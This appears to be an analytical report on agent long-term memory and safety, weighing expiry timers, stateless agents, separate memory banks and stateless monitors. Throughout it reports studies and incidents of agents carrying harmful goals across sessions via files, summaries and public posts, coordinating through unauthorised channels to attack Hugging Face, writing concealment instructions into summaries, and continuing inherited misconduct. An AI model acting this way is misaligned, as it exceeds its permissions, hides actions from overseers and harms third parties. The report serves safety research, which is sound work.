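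Let *w* be the chance that an agent using a note saves a new one with the same aim. Under a fixed limit, each note produces an average of *wT*/*g* successors, and the aim dies out if this is below 1. For a note used weekly, that requires *w* to be below 25 per cent. With renewal, the same note gets about 54 uses, so *w* must be below 2 per cent. A designer could make the fixed limit stricter by giving every summary or follow-up note the date of the oldest entry behind it. The system would then have to track where each note came from, and copies can end up in many places. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists logs, summaries, search indexes, "reflected lessons" and shared stores as places where deleted information may survive.

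### Why a fact is easier to check than an aim

Copilot can check a note about the test command against the file it cites, but it has to judge for itself whether a preference still applies. GitHub stores preferences with citations too, and these may include the user's own words, but the words show only that the user said them. "Ignore the message and finish the migration" would quote the engineer accurately without showing that the order was for one night. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, even agents that had the full conversation sometimes acted unsafely, so Copilot could misjudge a preference with every word available.

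Some entries also mix facts and aims. In GitHub's example about version numbers, the three cited lines can show that the numbers match, but not that they *must* match, which is a claim about what the team wants. Copilot's repository facts include "project-specific rules", and such a rule can pass the citation check without anyone examining its purpose.

By acting on an aim, an agent can even produce evidence for it. Suppose the migration agent follows its note and writes a new script with no way to pause. Its next note, "Migrations in this project run to completion", can cite that script. The check would succeed because the code does work that way, and each success could renew the entry.

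Some aims could be linked to a condition that software can check. If the engineer's instruction included its job number, the software could delete the note when the job closed. That would suit temporary orders better than a 28-day timer, which is far too long for an instruction meant for one night. But a standing preference has no closing date, and only the person who expressed it can say whether it still holds.

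### Experiments on forgetting that measure safety

*MemEvoBench* points out that most memory benchmarks measure accuracy or invented information and miss a gradual decline in safety. No published experiment appears to compare how many unsafe actions occur when memories expire on a fixed deadline and when each use renews them, but several are close enough to be useful.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested one memory design that keeps only a fixed number of recent items. Its violation rate stayed at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 as the office assistant's history grew, while designs that kept more and searched it more broadly reached 0.3 to 0.5. The absolute rates are overestimates, because a human annotator agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the automatic judge attributed to memory.

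Something other than forgetting may have protected the recent-items design. A tree-shaped memory that folds old entries into summaries scored 0.6 on the researchers' scale of forgetting, close to the recent-items design's 0.7, but had one of the largest increases in violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how widely a design searches its history and how much it summarises.

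Their tests of OpenClaw and a similar platform give a better reason to delete old entries. In each test, the agent's memory held a workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words) of routine, unrelated notes. Violations rose with the amount of unrelated notes in all seven combinations of model and platform, although the dangerous note stayed the same. Deleting harmless entries might therefore make an agent safer even if the timer leaves the harmful one in place.

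Other researchers have tried to forget selectively. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, add slight random noise to the numerical form in which an agent's memories are searched, because planted memories tend to be less stable under it. The system then lowers the weight *w* of suspicious entries in later searches:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\, e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + ks)(1 - c)$$

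Here *s* is how suspicious the entry looks, *c* is how useful and reliable it has been, and λ₀ and *k* are constants. The method cut the success of one kind of attack by over 95 per cent on an agent that handles medical records. But the last factor makes useful entries fade more slowly, and an entry with *c* equal to 1 would not fade at all. An entrenched aim that helps an agent finish its tasks could last this way, and an honest note by the agent may not look unstable.

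Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *FSFM* that they removed 100 per cent of security risks while keeping more than 70 per cent of high-value content. They work for China Mobile and used data from the company's own assistant. Their security claim is based on deliberately deleting dangerous content, which they treat separately from decay over time, so it is weak evidence that an expiry timer improves security.

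Forgetting can also remove memories that protect the agent. In *The Envelope Layer* (2026), attacks succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases when the agent had no memory of them, 6.2 per cent when it remembered the attack failing, and 81.2 per cent when it remembered the attack succeeding. With both memories, the rate was 41.2 or 43.8 per cent, depending on their order. These results are preliminary, and the tests did not include memories that expire on a timer. If the results hold more widely, an expiry rule that happened to delete the memory of the failure first could leave the agent more vulnerable than one with no memory of the attack.

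A proper trial of expiry would have to count both kinds of error. Its scoring could follow *PersistBench* (2026), which penalises an agent when memories intrude where they don't belong or make it sycophantic, and when it fails to use memories that would help.

### What a deadline does that a reviewer can't

Expiry needs nobody's attention. It works equally well on the first entry of the day and the four-hundredth, and it removes harmful notes that look harmless, which reviewers would probably accept. If an entry would otherwise cause harm at a steady rate for *L* days, a fixed deadline of *T* days prevents a share of that harm equal to

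$$1 - \frac{T}{L}$$

A 28-day deadline prevents 92 per cent of the harm from an entry that would otherwise have lasted a year. It prevents more harm than reviewers with the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers whenever the entry would have lasted more than about 32 days.

The assumption that harm builds up steadily favours the deadline. One skipped check can destroy a database on day 2, before the note expires, while a reviewer who refused the note would have prevented the loss. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a permission note led to unsafe actions in the next session. A shorter deadline would help, but the agent would lose more of what it had learned.

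The timer deletes good entries as well as bad ones. A team that migrates its databases once a quarter might need the warning "Take a backup first; the last migration lost two tables". Copilot would delete it about two months before the next migration, unless other work kept it in use. The loss could be dangerous and could go unnoticed, as when a summary drops an instruction. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible. Expired entries could go into an archive that only people can search.

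A team could also combine the two safeguards by letting entries expire on a fixed date unless a person renews them. Suppose Dana's agents save 400 entries a day and one in twenty proves useful enough that someone wants to keep it. In an eight-hour shift, she would have 20 entries to review and 24 minutes for each, instead of 72 seconds. If the system recorded each use, she could also see how the agent had used a note, which she can't see when the agent first proposes it. But the billing migration happened on day 14, so her review would have come two weeks too late to stop it.

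## Running agents without persistent memory

A 28-day deadline gives a bad entry up to four weeks to do damage. A stateless agent never has the entry, because it starts every session without saved memory from earlier ones. In the memory loop, retrieval returns nothing and the agent acts only on its current input and goals:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \varnothing,\ g_t)$$

An agent without persistent memory could not save the rule "Always finish the migration, even if told to wait." When it began the billing migration two weeks later, it would know nothing about Monday's order, so no saved rule would conflict with a colleague's request to wait. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, none of the seven models did anything unsafe until it had memories.

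If one session in ten thousand picks up an odd aim from its context, removing memory doesn't change that rate. It only makes it harder for the aim to carry over to later sessions. The agent also loses useful warnings, such as the one about taking a backup before a migration.

### The price in merged code

The best public measure of memory's value is a GitHub A/B test that compared Copilot with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83 per cent when it did not. Without memory, the agent would therefore need about 108 pull requests, instead of 100, to get 90 merged, assuming the extra tasks were of similar difficulty. Memory made less difference to Copilot's code review, where 77 per cent of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75 per cent without.

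GitHub reports *p* < 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It doesn't give sample sizes, but with two equal groups and a standard test, a *p*-value that low would require roughly 930 pull requests per group for the first result and 18,000 rated comments per group for the second.

The seven points are harder to interpret, because a merge shows only that a developer accepted the change, not that it was correct or safe. An agent that remembers a team's naming conventions might get more work accepted without writing sounder code. GitHub was also measuring its own product. At the time, Copilot saved only facts about repositories, many of which people could have put in a read-only file, so a team that chose read-only memory over no memory might keep part of the benefit.

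Other results vary in size and direction. SE-Agent's saved strategies produced twice GitHub's gain, but were tested on only 50 problems. In *SkillsBench*, agents did worse with guidance from an earlier session than with none.

*SkillHorizon* (2026) compares steps that depended on earlier outputs within single long tasks. When those outputs were still in the agent's context (the text a model can read at once), 84.5 per cent of results passed their first check, compared with 77.2 per cent when the outputs had dropped out. Further attempts narrowed the gap to 1.9 points, but the average number of extra checks doubled from 0.17 to 0.34. This is an association, and the steps may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that agents can often make up for lost information by doing more work, which a stateless agent would have to do in every session.

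### Separate banks, resets and a monitor with no memory

A developer can restrict agents' memory without removing it entirely. In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests running some instances without memory, dividing the rest among several independent memory banks, periodically deleting saved memories, or limiting how much context instances get.

The instances without memory could serve as a comparison group. If they stop when a colleague asks and those with memory carry on, something in the memory store is probably causing the difference.

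Separate banks limit how far an aim can travel. Suppose that a deployment runs *N* sessions a year, each with a chance *p* of saving an aim that goes on to spread through its bank. If the sessions are divided equally among *B* banks, the chance that any given bank picks up such an aim is

$$1 - (1-p)^{N/B}$$

If the whole deployment produces one such aim a year on average, a single shared bank has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one that year, and every later session would then be exposed. With ten separate banks, each has a 9.5 per cent chance. But if the deployment produces a hundred such aims a year, nearly every bank will get at least one. Using separate banks also means that a lesson learned in one has to be learned again in the other nine.

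A reset deletes the entire store at once. Under an expiry rule, an aim can outlast the note that first recorded it if the agent copies it into a newer one, but a reset removes both notes and any summary of them. With a reset every 28 days, entries saved at a steady rate would last 14 days on average. The reset would also delete useful entries, including some saved the previous afternoon.

Mallen seems to expect more from a stateless monitor, a copy of the AI that watches the agent's actions but can't read its long-term memory. In the migration case, the monitor would see the agent ignore a request to pause, but wouldn't have read a note that made this seem normal. However, it might miss a bad action without the context to recognise it, and it would need more compute because it couldn't reuse the agent's own computation. Mallen includes the monitor, repeated audits and using the AI itself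 to look for spreading aims among the measures that could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability. He doesn't include making the working agents stateless.

### Goals that agents saved in files

Mallen also points out that shared code and Slack channels can act as long-term memory without anyone designing them to. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether goals could survive this way after agents lost their memory tools.

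They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) led a model to pursue a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not yet achieve. In one scenario, the agent wanted to delete a folder containing a team's only copy of its operating instructions, but had no permission to delete anything. In the second session, the same model had an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task and the missing permission. In each run, the goal counted as achieved only if the agent recorded it in the first session and carried it out in the second.

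This happened in 71 per cent of runs with memory, and in 34 per cent when another model screened each note before it was stored. It happened in 11 per cent of runs with no memory tools and no mention of memory in the prompt. Without memory tools, the first agents still wrote the goal into a file in 74 per cent of sessions, but this usually did not lead to the same result because the second agent had to find and open the file during unrelated work, whereas the system loaded memory automatically.

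Removing the store prevented about 85 per cent of the successes, compared with 52 per cent for the screening model. The results differed a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios, but its successor acted on the goal in only 6. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on goals in 15 scenarios with memory and in none without it.

The experiment shows that the route exists, but not how often agents would use it. Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour and arranged the later opportunity themselves. No agent pursued the goal in control runs without the misleading prompt. But they did not search again for prompts suited to the version without memory, so 11 per cent may be below what a determined search would find. Every file survived between sessions, so an operator could have closed the route by wiping the disk.

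Das and colleagues also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the session that saved a goal in memory and the session that could act on it. These sessions could add notes but not delete any. In five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, later agents still acted on the goal nearly as often as the test allowed. In another, an agent in an intervening session recorded a warning that the saved instruction was malicious, and the goal had no further effect. Memory can therefore preserve corrections as well as bad goals, and resetting it deletes both.

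Upgrading to a new model doesn't clear the memory store either. In half of the model pairs that Das and colleagues tried, the successor acted on the saved goal at least as often as the model that wrote it.

### Summaries within a long session

An agent can also pursue an aim for a long time within a single session. When a task produces more text than fits in the context, the system uses compaction, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as replacing the working history with a shorter version so that the run can continue. A job lasting several days might involve many compactions. Each summary functions much like a memory write, since it preserves what happened earlier and what the agent was trying to do.

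Compaction can drop a safety instruction, as it did for the OpenClaw user whose agent began deleting emails. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to save files between sessions because "compaction isn't sufficient". A developer who follows that advice for a long job gives the agent a kind of persistent memory, even if the product has no feature by that name.

A summary can also add content that nobody asked for. Das and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI that its models wrote unauthorised instructions into their own summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. An approval screen attached to the memory store would not have shown these instructions to anyone.

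### Message boards and public posts in July 2026

In two incidents from July 2026, agents passed information and aims to each other outside any memory feature. The larger one happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models communicated through unauthorised channels.

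Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave a newly arrived agent a dossier of earlier work, and the new agent then became a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to that coordinator.

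Newcomers took up the board's projects quickly. During the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, although Wijk and colleagues say the agents realised that this was unethical and outside their task. Many already wanted to find a way to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally set them impossible tasks. The board gave them a particular plan and other agents to carry it out with.

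Most of these agents were running at the same time, so the case is more like a conversation than a note left for next month. But some joined days after the first message, and the practice itself began earlier. Forlini (2026), reporting for *Fortune* on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, writes that the staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, more than two months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case in its own tests. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its 2026 *Incident Report*. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Das and colleagues cite the incident as one in which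 misaligned goals also survived compaction.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it warns against assuming that agents would behave this way elsewhere. It found no resulting real-world harm. But disabling every agent's memory feature would not have stopped either exchange.

### Do models continue misconduct they inherit?

A message from an earlier agent does harm only if a later agent acts on it. Researchers test for this with continuation evaluations, which put a model into a context where misconduct is already under way and record whether the model continues it.

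Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, built 20 such scenarios, covering work including incident response, medical communication and finance. Each model faced every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, and the unfinished record of an agent about to do the harmful thing, followed by the word "Continue". A protected log recorded what the model did.

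| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the model carried out the prohibited action. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to complete most of the direct requests, but it finished the same action more than half the time when another agent appeared to have started it. A developer who tested only the first two forms would have trusted the model too much.

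The completeness of the inherited plan seemed to matter more than its length. When Wu and colleagues cut the record short, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still included a fully specified action, and in none of the 38 that broke off in the middle of ordinary text or reasoning. This part of the study was exploratory, but if the pattern holds, a saved command may be more dangerous than a long, unfinished argument for it.

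The evidence is still thin. A modified Qwen model wrote all the inherited records, so they may not resemble mistakes agents make on their own. Each model attempted each form of a scenario once, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent. Das and colleagues cite separate work in which models continued sabotage they would not have started.

Around August 2026, researchers working with AISI staff announced an evaluation that would cover several channels for inherited misconduct and was due to be published within weeks. AISI's list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 does not include it, though it may have been published elsewhere. Until someone publishes such a test, developers have little basis for deciding which channel to close first.

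### What "no memory" has to cover

An agent should be called stateless only if it begins each session in a state that earlier agents could not have changed. That rules out saved files, summaries from other sessions, and shared accounts or services where one agent can leave text for the next. It also rules out public websites that agents can both write to and read.

Operators may not know which of these routes are open. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluations and found several in which supposedly separate runs could share a network, a workspace or an account. They also describe a simple check: put a unique marker in one run and see whether another can read it. With the default settings of one coding agent's software, the second run could read the marker, but not when they switched off the network in its environment. An operator could run the same check between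 Monday's session and Tuesday's.

A coding agent can't pass that test completely, because its job is to change code that later sessions will read. The closest practical version would keep only the proposed code change, after someone had reviewed it, and delete everything else at the end of the session. Code review would then be the main check on what one session passes to the next. Such review worked at least once in the AISI incident, when a maintainer refused to approve malicious code that an agent had submitted. That maintainer was protecting their own project and looking at the code itself, which are better conditions than most memory reviewers have.

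A rule that people must approve every entry in the official memory store has the same gap. The earlier formula for how far an aim spreads assumed that memory was the only channel. If the aim reaches *R*ₘ later sessions on average through the store and *R*ₒ by other routes, and the routes don't overlap, the total at a catch rate of *c* is

$$R = R_m(1-c) + R_o$$

Even perfect reviewers can only block what agents pass on through the memory store. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, removing the store had the same effect as refusing every entry, and the later agent still carried out the goal in 11 per cent of runs. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent is more likely to save a note in a file after a reviewer has refused it.

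A company could extend the rule to every file an agent writes, but reviewers would then face the kind of volume at which Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Das and colleagues would instead check, just before the agent acts, whether the current task justifies the action. For the billing migration, that means checking whether anyone on that job had told the agent to ignore a request to wait, regardless of where it got the idea.
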